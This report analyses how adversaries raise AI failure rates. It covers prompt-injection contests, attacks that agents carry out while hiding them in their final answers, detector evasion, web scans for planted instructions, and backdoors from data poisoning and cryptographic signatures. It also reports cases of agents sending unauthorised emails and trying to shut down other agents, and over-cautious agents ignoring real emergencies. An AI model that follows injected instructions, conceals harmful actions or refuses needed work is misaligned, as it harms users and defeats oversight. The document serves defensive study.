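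The organisers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, two of which, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest. A single query made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten queries most models failed in nearly all scenarios. These rates are much higher than during the search because the organisers had selected attacks that worked. An attacker is in the same position after finishing a search, or after buying or copying the results of somebody else's.

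### Counting tries before the first success

A more direct test for independent tries is to count how many an attacker makes before the first success. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) did this in a public contest with 839 participants. Participants wrote emails to a simulated user, trying to make the user's AI assistant send an unauthorised message when it read them. They knew in general how the defences worked. After each submission they learned which stages had succeeded, such as getting past the detector, and failed tries carried no penalty.

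The table covers the teams that eventually beat each of three detectors in the first phase.

| Detector | Average tries before first success | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 | 426 |
| TaskTracker, which monitors the model's internal activity | 159 | 519 |
| Language model acting as judge | 506 | 948 |

The standard deviation of the number of tries was between 1.9 and 4.8 times the average, whereas the two would be about equal if every try had the same small chance of success. Most likely many teams got through quickly while a few needed very many tries, either because the teams differed in skill or because they arrived with methods that had already worked on another level. The average of 506 tries is therefore a poor guide to how many any particular attacker will need.

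These averages also leave out every team that gave up. In one version of the task, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat the text classifier, 32% beat the judge and 17% beat all the defences at once. Including the unsuccessful teams would raise the estimate of attackers' effort, perhaps by much more for the judge.

The judge looked far stronger in a static test. When Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran it on all the first-phase emails that had made the assistant use its email tool, it flagged 99.4%. That is consistent with a third of teams getting past it, since a team could send hundreds of emails and needed only one to get through.

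Searching didn't always work, however. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 371,000 submissions in the first phase succeeded at every stage. This was partly because success at one stage made success at another less likely, unlike in the earlier example of four separate guesses. The assistant used the email tool for about 19% of the emails that the detectors caught but only 4% of those they missed, so wording that got the assistant to act also tended to trigger the detectors.

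Before the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody then solved the levels that gave GPT-4o-mini all the defences together. This is the best evidence here that defenders can push $q$ very low, although it can't establish that $q$ is zero. A system with a $q$ of 0.3% would survive 1,000 independent tries about 5% of the time. The task was also narrow, and the organisers changed so many things at once that they can't tell which changes worked.

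### When more of the input is hostile

Besides trying repeatedly, an attacker can gain by controlling more of what a system reads. A few experiments have directly varied the share an attacker controls. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to decide whether claims were true using ten passages that a search tool had retrieved. The researchers replaced some of the passages with false ones, which contained misleading evidence but no hidden instructions.

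| False passages out of ten | Wrong verdicts, average of five agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 40.2% |
| 3 | 55.8% |
| 5 | 57.9% |

The first false passage caused most of the increase in errors, adding 32 percentage points to the error rate, while going from three to five added only 2. If exposure meant the share of passages that are false, the weighted average from the first section would give an error rate of about 17% at 10% exposure, even if every false passage were certain to cause a wrong verdict. The measured rate was 40.2%. The weighted average treats inputs as separate uses, but all ten passages fed into the same verdict, so one false passage in ten exposed every verdict to attack. For an agent that reads many sources before it acts, the share of its decisions that include any hostile material is probably a better measure of exposure than the share of the material that is hostile.

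The five agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o. Zhan and colleagues repeated the test with five false passages on newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average error rate fell to 42.5%, and Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 26.3%. These percentages exclude cases in which the agent declined to give a verdict. They also measure wrong answers rather than harm, so the roughly fivefold increase in errors from 7.9% to 40.2% is not a failure multiplier.

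Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, found a more gradual decline. They had GPT-4o steer a simulated robot towards a red can and replaced between 30% and 100% of the operator's instructions with hostile ones. Performance fell fairly steadily as the hostile share rose. On a scale that rewards finding the can and gives partial credit for exploring, the robot scored 0.5 without attacks. Averaged over the different shares, it scored 0.22 when the hostile instructions were openly destructive and 0.13 when they sounded reasonable but led it away from the can. Defences restored the score to about 0.5 against the openly destructive instructions but raised it only to 0.23 against the reasonable-sounding ones. When the room also contained fixed and moving obstacles, the decline levelled off once about 70% of the instructions were hostile,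 because by then the obstacles were the limiting factor.

The difference in shape may come from the tasks. The robot acts on one instruction at a time, and a good instruction can repair some of the harm from a bad one, whereas a fact-checking agent reaches a single verdict from everything it has read. This is a guess, because there are only two experiments and they used different models and measures. Some older evidence also fits the general pattern. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used set of tests for prompt injection, reports a 92% attack success rate against GPT-4o on tasks that involved reading web pages and posting in a workplace chat. It suggests the rate was so high because attackers controlled much of what the agent read there.

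### Why attack success rates differ so much between tests

Of the two attack success rates given above for Meta SecAlign, the 2% came from static templates and the 96% from a search aimed at the model itself. Abdelnabi and colleagues measured a rate of 32% by replaying emails that people had written to attack other models in their contest. All three figures can be correct, but only the 96% describes an adversary who targets this particular system and can keep querying it.

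Even adaptive tests vary widely in how many tries they allow the attacker. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a paper on a language model for personal devices, describes a test by the developers that allows at most six rounds per scenario. Franco's tree search could make about 24 queries. Nasr and colleagues mention a standard method that uses 256,000 queries to produce one short attack. If $q$ were 0.5% and the tries were independent, the attack success rate for the same system would be 3% with six tries, 11% with 24, and 92% with 500.

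An attack's success also depends on the target model. Nasr and colleagues beat the PIGuard detector 71% of the time. When PIGuard protected a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the automatically generated adaptive attacks in *AutoDojo* (2026) succeeded only 8.2% of the time, and static attacks 0.0%. The adaptive attacks still succeeded more often than static attacks did against the unprotected model. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when it wasn't under attack, from 89.5% to 54.4%. Most of those extra failures are probably harmless, but if they are counted, the detector made the benign setting worse.

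In another AutoDojo test, on banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when users left the agent the most freedom to decide what to do, and 13.9% of the time when they specified the task fully. Users can therefore change a system's attack success rate even when the model and its defences stay the same.

Even the definition of success can change a result severalfold. If Franco had required only one of the five judging models to rate a response as harmful, the combined rate for Opus 4.8 would have been 10.39%, compared with 1.37% if all five had been required. Opus 4.8 also ranks worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes are enough, but better when three or more are required.

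These rates measure how often systems fail once somebody attacks, in tests where the attackers competed for prizes or used a program to do the work. The tests don't show how often real attackers make this much effort, so the rates don't forecast how often systems fail in real use. Replacing the 10% placeholder in the first section's weighted average with the 3.4% per attempt from the 2025 agent contest gives an overall failure rate of 0.103% when one input in 1,000 is an attack and 0.43% when one in ten is.

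## How attackers choose targets and respond to defences

An estimate of risk needs the chance of an attack as well as the attack success rate. The standard formula in security analysis includes both:

$$\text{risk} = P(A) \times P(S \mid A) \times C$$

Here $P(A)$ is the probability of an attack, $P(S \mid A)$ is the probability that an attack succeeds if it takes place, and $C$ is the harm a successful attack does. Analysts call the three factors threat, vulnerability and consequence. If a company estimates a 20% chance of an attack on its payment software this year, a 10% chance that the attack would succeed, and a loss of 1 million dollars if it did, its risk is 20,000 dollars a year.

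In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defend the US Department of Homeland Security's use of probabilistic risk analysis to assess bioterrorism. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, had objected that terrorists watch the country's defences and adapt to them. The committee wanted the department to derive the probability of each attack from a model of terrorists' goals, rather than ask intelligence experts to estimate it.

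Ezell and colleagues reply that officials already act on experts' judgments about attacks, and that numbers make those judgments clearer. Their example is a US intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write it, meant odds of 65:35 in favour, but the State Department took it to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20. Readers would have seen this disagreement if the estimates had been given as numbers, though that would not have made any of them more accurate.

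Ezell and colleagues propose to account for adaptation by estimating attack probabilities from the current defences and what experts know about the terrorists, then updating the estimates whenever the defences change. They see no fundamental difference between this and estimating probabilities for a natural hazard or a machine. Defenders can rarely tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, so Ezell and colleagues suggest showing officials both the old and new estimates.

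### What the attacker can find out

Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that attackers differ fundamentally from earthquakes. An attacker can do research before striking, and will then act on information that the defender may not have.

In the main example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks. Both sides know that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills 1 million people if nobody has prepared for it. The defender can guard one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts the deaths at either target to 200,000. The attacker cares only about succeeding, so the defences don't affect which attack they choose.

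Under the standard analysis, the attacker will choose attack B, and the defender should guard only against B. Doing so leaves 60,000 expected deaths (60% of 100,000), compared with 120,000 if the defender splits the budget.

Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker goes ahead with B. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A, which succeeds 30% of the time, adding a 12% chance of a successful attack on A (0.4 × 0.3). The expected numbers of lives saved are

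$$\text{guard only B: } 0.6 \times 900{,}000 = 540{,}000$$

$$\text{split the defence: } (0.6 + 0.12) \times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000$$

Splitting now saves 36,000 more lives, although neither target has become weaker. This happens only if the attacker's research could change which target is the better one to attack. If the research could only move B's chance of success to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%, B would remain the better attack whatever the attacker learned, and the defender should still guard B.

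The table shows expected deaths under Brown and Cox's assumptions. In the last row, the attacker can research both attacks and chooses A if both would work.

| What the attacker can find out | Guard only B | Split the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Expected deaths in the last case are no lower than in the second row, because the attacker gives up only when both attacks would have failed anyway. They are far higher than in the second row if the defender has guarded only B. Brown and Cox nevertheless describe the last case as having the lowest risk, because it is the only one in which the attacker may decide not to attack.

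A defender who doesn't know which row applies can split, the option with the least bad worst case. Brown and Cox recommend this robust approach. It results in 60,000 extra deaths if the attacker turns out to know nothing. If only the first two rows were possible, splitting would give fewer expected deaths whenever the chance that the attacker could research B was above 62.5%.

### Estimates that change the attack

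The probability that an attack succeeds also depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait. Suppose the chance of success varies from day to day, evenly between 0% and 100%. An attacker who strikes on a random day succeeds half the time. One who waits for a day with at least a 90% chance will wait ten days on average and then succeed about 95% of the time. The attacker in the first section who waited for a low sun used this strategy. Brown and Cox conclude that an estimate of the probability of success means little unless the analyst also specifies how long the attacker is willing to wait.

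An attacker who learns the defender's estimates can make them wrong. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five attacks by likelihood. The attacker skips the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. The attacker then chooses the third, which makes the ranking wrong. A less confident attacker might instead choose whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, in which case any ranking, even a random one, would come true.

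Records of past attacks can also mislead defenders. In another invented example, attack A has succeeded in 46% of attempts and B in 11%, so A looks like the weakness to fix. But skilled attackers made most of the attempts at A, and unskilled attackers made nearly all the attempts at B. B works better for both groups. Skilled attackers succeed in 91% of attempts with B and 50% with A, while unskilled attackers succeed in 10% with B and 5% with A. If the defender blocks A, attackers who switch to B will roughly double their success rate. Attack success rates for an AI system could mislead its operators in the same way if the best testers all concentrated on one kind of attack.

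Ezell and colleagues partly address this by proposing to revise the estimates after every change in the defences, but their procedure doesn't account for what the attacker later learns without the defender's knowledge. The formula is most useful where there are many attackers and each has little effect on the total. A mail provider can estimate next week's spam quite well from last week's, but a ministry facing one well-informed intelligence service has no comparable record.

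### Planning for the worst attack

As an alternative, Brown and Cox point to US military planners, who ask how well a system's operators could cope with the worst attack that an adversary is capable of making. Operations researchers call this kind of analysis a defender-attacker-defender model. The defender first chooses a set of defences $d$. The attacker sees them and chooses the attack $a$ that will do the most damage. The defender then makes the response $r$ that limits the damage. If $L$ is the resulting loss, the best defence is the one that achieves

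$$\min_{d}\,\max_{a}\,\min_{r}\; L(d, a, r)$$

This expression contains no probability of attack. For example, imagine that an AI agent pays a company's invoices, and an attacker can reach the agent through its email or a supplier database. A successful attack costs the company 100,000 dollars, or 30,000 if trained staff can take over quickly. The company can afford either to secure one route completely or to train the staff. If nine in ten attacks came by email, as experts might predict, securing email would leave an expected loss of 10,000 dollars per attack. But an attacker who sees that email is secured will use the database and cost the company 100,000. Training the staff limits the loss to 30,000 by either route.

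The model is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the attacker sees every defence and always finds the most damaging attack. The defender also has to list the possible attacks in advance, which is difficult with language models. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences whose designers had tested them, but not against the attacks that worked.

### Why measured failure rates age

The defender-attacker-defender model covers only one exchange, but real attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. Each defence changes which attack is worth making next. The result is adversarial drift, meaning drift that attackers cause on purpose.

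Suppose attackers use a method that succeeds 20% of the time and have another that succeeds 10% of the time. The defenders then block the first method so well that it succeeds only 1% of the time. A test that replays last month's attacks will correctly measure a twentyfold drop in the success rate of those attacks. Once the attackers switch to the second method, however, they will succeed 10% of the time, so the defence will have only halved their success rate.

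Attackers move towards the inputs that a model handles badly, and the better a defence works against their old method, the more they gain by changing it. In a benign setting, inputs also drift, but not towards the model's weaknesses in particular. A hospital may make its sepsis model worse by buying a new blood analyser, but it doesn't choose the analyser for that purpose.

Phishers, who use fake websites to trick people into giving up passwords, have to adapt especially often. Apruzzese (2022) explained in a conference talk that a phishing site becomes useless as soon as it appears on a blocklist, so phishers have to keep evading detection. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing messages at five companies over ten months. All the messages had passed every security layer before employees reported them, and the researchers describe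 sophisticated evasion techniques as increasingly common. Fraudsters and malware makers adapt in much the same way.

The same cycle has run faster in research on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year and got around seven of them. Some of the defences had only interfered with a calculation that many attackers make from a model's internal values. The paper concludes that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Companies that run language models now plan for future attacks. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection is not a problem that one solves and moves on from.

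### Failures that defences cause

A defence, like the PIGuard detector, can raise the failure rate on ordinary inputs, because a system that flags more attacks may also flag more legitimate requests. *SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) tested this with AI agents for emergency services, which had simulated tools for sending out responders, issuing public alerts and looking up citizens' records. It used 190 scenarios built from real emergency-call transcripts, disaster messages and collections of known attacks, running all of them on one model and 45 on each of two others.

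One defence added an instruction telling the agent to hold back and pass the matter to a human when in doubt. The table compares agents with and without this instruction.

| Model | Successful attacks, without | Successful attacks, with | Missed emergencies, without | Missed emergencies, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7% | 1.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 44.4% | 100% |
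| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 62.5% | 100% |

Two of the three models stopped responding to real emergencies altogether. The researchers counted passing a case to a human as success only where they had decided this was enough, so a human dispatcher might have handled some of these emergencies in practice. The agents also missed many emergencies without added caution. Haiku missed 18% of those in call transcripts but 83% of those in short disaster messages, apparently because of how the messages were written.

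The weighted average from the first section shows when such a defence is worthwhile. If it lowers the attack success rate by $\Delta a$ and raises the failure rate on ordinary inputs by $\Delta b$, it reduces the overall failure rate only if

$$e\,\Delta a > (1 - e)\,\Delta b$$

where $e$ is again exposure. For Haiku, $\Delta a$ is 0.9 percentage points and $\Delta b$ is 27.5, so caution would pay only if about 97% of messages were attacks. This treats every ordinary message as an emergency and every failure as equally harmful, which is too simple for a real control room. Still, on these figures, no emergency service should add this instruction.

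A content filter also caused failures. Microsoft's Azure platform, through which the researchers used GPT-5, blocked between 11 and 15 attack messages under each defence, but it also blocked some real emergencies. Without added caution, GPT-5's share of missed emergencies rose from 62.5% to 66.7% when these were counted. The percentages are consistent with the filter blocking one of nine emergencies, which is too small a sample to estimate how often this happens.

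Yusuf and colleagues had better results with a more selective defence. It marks text from outsiders as untrusted, and sends an important action to a human only if that text matches a list of known attack patterns. No model missed more emergencies with this defence than with no defence at all, and GPT-5 missed far fewer. But one attack on Sonnet, written to avoid the listed patterns, persuaded the agent to ignore a real emergency.

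The study didn't include attackers who adapt, and they might use such a defence against its owner. Anyone who knows the patterns could put them in hundreds of harmless messages, and the staff would have to check every message. Some people already try to provoke refusals. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a report from the security company Forcepoint, Sewani describes web pages with hidden text that tries to make an AI system refuse to discuss them, in one case by invoking copyright.

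### What attacks cost

Most real attackers have limited time and money, whereas this report has so far considered attackers willing to try anything that might work. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) ask why most Internet users seem to escape harm each year when so many take poor precautions. They answer that an attack on a large population has to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally help an attacker get into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

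Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that most Internet users can't each have a persistent attacker, because even if two million people were attacking the Internet's two billion users, there would be a thousand users for each attacker. An attacker who wants money will continue only while $qG > c$, where $q$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, $G$ is the gain from a successful attempt and $c$ is the cost of each attempt.

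An imperfect defence can make an attack unprofitable. Suppose an attack costs 10 cents to attempt, succeeds 5% of the time and brings in 10 dollars when it does. The average return is 50 cents per attempt, so the attacker makes a profit. A filter that stops 99% of the successes cuts the return to half a cent, and the attacker loses money. The programmer Simon Willison calls a filter that catches 99% of prompt injections "effectively worthless", because an attacker needs only one success to steal private data. He is right about an attacker who wants one company's data badly enough to keep trying, but the filter may be enough against someone who sends the same attack to a million strangers.

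Herley identifies two other obstacles. The first is finding victims worth the trouble when an attack requires work on each one. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs to be right once in 20 tries, the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among worthwhile victims than among everyone else. The second is turning access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit people to receive the money and send it on irreversibly, and each recruit can be used for only one or two transfers.

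These limits apply to attackers who want money. They do little to restrain an army, or the people who attacked Tay for fun.

Simple methods also seem to be the norm when the target is a machine-learning system. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the powerful attacks in research papers with the simple tactics that real attackers use. Gradients are calculated from a model's internal values. Apruzzese reports that the team searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that involved calculating them. This is weak evidence, since few victims would know how an attacker had built an input. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds a practical reason why gradients are hard to use against software that detects network intrusions. Outsiders can't normally see the detector's internal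 values, and it isn't designed to answer their queries.

### What scans of the web found

Prompt injections on public web pages give a rare view of what people actually try against AI systems. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 for nearly 4,000 known phrases and reviewed the matches by hand. They found injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. In tests on 13 models, the smaller ones followed injected instructions up to 8% of the time when pages were given as plain text, and about 1% of the time or less when pages kept their structure. Even at 8%, an agent reading pages at random would follow an injection about once in 1.5 million pages.

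Most of the injections came from the sites' own operators, and many were defensive, such as those meant to stop AI companies from copying personal information. After adding two more data sources, Khodayari and colleagues counted 15,387 injections. More than half tried to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense, while only 13 tried to steal data. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, so most people writing injections reused old wording instead of looking for something better.

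In April 2026, Google reported a similar scan of monthly archives of two to three billion pages. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a few crude attempts at theft or destruction. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google did not give the underlying counts. The attackers had apparently not adopted the data-theft methods that security researchers published in 2025.

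Forcepoint's report, published the same week, describes ten cases on live sites. One contains a hidden instruction for any agent with access to a payment account to send 5,000 dollars. Sewani takes the templates shared between sites as a sign of organised tools, but people could also have copied one another. Forcepoint also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells protection against such attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* noted that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

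All three scans looked for familiar phrases, so they would have found mostly simple attacks and missed well-disguised ones. Google's scan also left out most social media, and nobody scanned private email. The one-in-124,000 figure therefore describes the open web as a whole, while attackers can concentrate on pages and inboxes they expect agents to read.

### What cheaper attacks may change

Google expects prompt injections to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI agents are more valuable targets than older systems and attackers have begun to automate their work with AI. In the filter example, cutting the cost of an attempt from 10 cents to a tenth of a cent would make the attack profitable again, even if the filter still stopped 99% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. Operators could then see more attacks even if their own system had not changed.

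Lower costs may also lead attackers to target new victims. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a research prototype in which a language model runs an extortion attack for about 70 cents. Average ransom payments had passed 2 million dollars by 2025, as gangs concentrated on a few large organisations. If one target in 10,000 pays, an attacker who spends 70 cents per attempt breaks even on a payment of 7,000 dollars, while one who spends 700 dollars per attempt on skilled labour needs 7 million. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that attackers with AI agents will seek the largest total profit from many different victims, rather than the most damage to one. However, the 70 cents covers only the use of the model. The attacker still has to collect the money, and cheaper computing doesn't obviously make that easier.

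When many AI systems read the same source, each extra victim may cost an attacker nothing. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) estimates that an attacker could write a false news item for less than a cent and earn about 10 dollars from each AI trading agent that acted on it. A single agent would hardly be worth attacking, but 10,000 agents on the same feed would bring in 100,000 dollars if the estimate held at that scale.

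Defenders can try to make attacks use more resources again. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) models an AI-run attacker with a fixed budget facing a mix of real machines and honeypots, which are decoys that look vulnerable. Each probe uses some of the budget, and after each one the attacker must decide whether to continue or move on. If half the machines were decoys and the attacker could not tell them apart, about half the budget would be wasted. An attacker who learned to recognise the decoys would recover most of that loss, until the defenders built better decoys.

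## How adversaries change the odds of noticing a failure

An attacker who makes an AI system fail usually gains more if nobody notices. A bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer it spots the same day, and a company can lock out an intruder it knows about. In the first section's hypothetical example, operators miss 10% of ordinary failures but 50% of those that attackers cause. Attackers can produce a gap like this by making the failure look like normal work, planting a fault that stays dormant during tests, or overwhelming the people and programs that check the system.

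### Harm behind a finished task

Accidents often spoil the user's task. An agent leaves a form half empty or charges the wrong amount, and the user complains. An attacker may want something they can get without disrupting the task, such as a copy of a private file. The user then gets the answer they asked for and has no reason to look further.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a three-week competition in which participants used prompt injection against an agent working for a user. Gray Swan AI, which had also run the 2025 agent contest, held it with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, and the results came out in March 2026. To succeed, participants had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, the user asked for urgent emails, and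 the attacker tried to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. If the attack worked, the user would see an ordinary summary and miss the deadline.

A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model scored the final answer for concealment. Seven of the 41 scenarios were scored on the action alone. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates across the 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

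The results also indicate how often a harmful action stays hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action about 16% of the time, and its answer passed the concealment check in about 53% of those cases, which together give the 8.5%. Opus 4.5's answer passed in about 24% of such cases, which implies that it took the action about 2% of the time. Gemini was therefore about 8 times as likely as Opus to take the harmful action, but about 17 times as likely to take it without leaving a sign. But a model that resists attacks better doesn't always reveal more of those that succeed. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite took harmful actions less often than the older Nova 1 Premier, but when it did, its answers passed the concealment check slightly more often.

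These shares are a rough estimate of the miss rate for a user who reads only the final answer. Participants saw the answer before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only a quarter of their attempts, presumably the most promising ones. That would make the shares too high. But a busy user might overlook a clue that the judging model caught, so the shares could also be too low.

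Dziemian and colleagues call the success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single attack of this kind. The attackers could read the whole conversation and knew which action to target, advantages an outsider would rarely have, and the organisers had asked companies to turn off their extra filters. The models also date from 2025. When the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

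Checking that an agent has finished its task doesn't reveal much either. In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that operate a computer with its mouse, keyboard and command line. They planted a comment in a forum thread that the agent had to read for its task. They then inspected the computer's files and settings to see whether the agent had done what the user wanted, what the attacker wanted, or both.

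| Agent | Attacker's goal achieved | User's task also completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 of 50 cases | 27 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 of 50 cases | 14 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 of 50 cases | 12 of 12 |

In 53 of the 58 successful attacks, or 91%, the agent still finished the user's task. Across all cases, including failed attacks, the agents completed between 94% and 98% of users' tasks. An operator who tracked only task completion would think the system was working well. The study's design favoured this result to some extent, because Xiong and colleagues repeated the attack up to ten times per case until the agent did both the user's task and the attacker's in a single run. They also had no comparison without attacks, and their records don't show whether the agent warned the user about what it had done.

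Users could read the agent's log of its own steps, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. The log may also be incomplete, since *AgentSpy* (2026), a paper on a monitoring tool, points out that it contains only what the agent reports and so is good evidence only if the agent is cooperative. The tool instead records network traffic and the requests that programs make to the operating system. Somebody still has to examine these records, but they don't depend on the agent's account.

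People who check an agent's work tend to look for mistakes rather than sabotage. In the user study *Are You Sure?* (2026), 75.9% of participants said they check what the AI has done, but they noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in a medical task, which they had rated the riskiest. One participant said he checked only for small errors because he trusted the AI with the logic. People also miss failures when nobody is attacking the agent. The 36 people overseeing agents in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the output, but still missed silent defects in the code. A high miss rate under attack may therefore partly reflect how often people miss failures without an attacker.

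Adaptive attacks beat automatic detectors, but detectors also have a different problem. They look for text that resembles an attack, and some attacks contain nothing unusual. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two detectors on 8,400 emails in which the hostile and harmless versions differed by one clause. The hostile version claimed an authority that the user had never given. One detector, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, had an area under the curve of 0.59, only slightly better than chance. The same clause might be true in another office, and a detector can't distinguish the two cases from the email alone.

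### Faults that stay dormant during tests

Testers usually judge a model by running it on a sample of inputs and counting the errors. A poisoned model can pass such a test because it misbehaves only when its trigger appears. An attacker can choose a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary use and then supply it on purpose. If the trigger appears in one ordinary input in 10 million, a sample of a million ordinary inputs has only about a 10% chance of including it. An accidental fault that often causes trouble in ordinary use is easier to find, because it will also appear often in the sample.

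An attacker may need very little material to plant such a fault. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. One hundred documents were too few, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

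The 250 documents were enough to poison even the largest model, although they made up only 0.00016% of its training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that attackers need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text, and matching that percentage in the largest model would have taken about 5,400. Anyone inspecting the largest model's training text for the attack would be looking for one part in about 620,000.

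Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. They taught a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the models still refused harmful requests and performed about as well on standard tests as models trained without poisoned data, so a tester would see normal scores for both safety and ability.

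These attacks involved simple behaviours, and poisoning a model to carry out a complicated plan may take more documents. Further training on clean data also weakened the fault that made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether faults from early training survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, so they don't claim to have shown a complete attack on a product.

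A fault can also lie dormant outside the model. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which someone other than an agent's owner added instructions to an editable document that the agent relied on. The instructions told the agent to behave in particular ways on named occasions, which made them look less suspicious than plain rules. The agent then sent unauthorised emails, removed people from a chat server and tried to shut down other agents. Testing the language model beforehand would not have revealed the fault, because the fault was in the document.

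### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker can activate. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable in practice, given certain assumptions. Their attacker trains the model, which gives far more control than slipping documents into someone else's training data. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a program that approves loans. The program is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits.

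The proof covers any model, provided the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. It uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the digits in an application contain a valid signature, the backdoored program gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as a clean program. The tester would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two programs differ. The proof assumes that nobody can do this with a realistic amount of computing power, as banks and websites already do when they rely on signatures.

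Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for a much narrower group of models. Even a tester with full access to the finished model and its training data can't efficiently distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. This holds for random Fourier features, a method that transforms the data with randomly chosen waves before fitting a simple model, and for networks with one hidden layer of random units. The attacker uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

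This stronger result also depends on unproven assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. For random Fourier features, the problem is continuous learning with errors, whose difficulty is linked to that of problems about grids of points in many dimensions. For the networks, it is sparse principal component analysis, which here means finding a faint pattern hidden in random data. Neither proof shows that someone could plant a backdoor in a large language model that a full inspection would miss.

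*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that a backdoor is harder to hide when the attacker can only poison data. If training on the poisoned examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can use the same training to produce a model that recognises it too. Making the trigger too complicated for the defender to learn this way would also prevent the attacker from installing it. In Kaneko's tests on four language models, the defender could reconstruct every version of the backdoor that worked.

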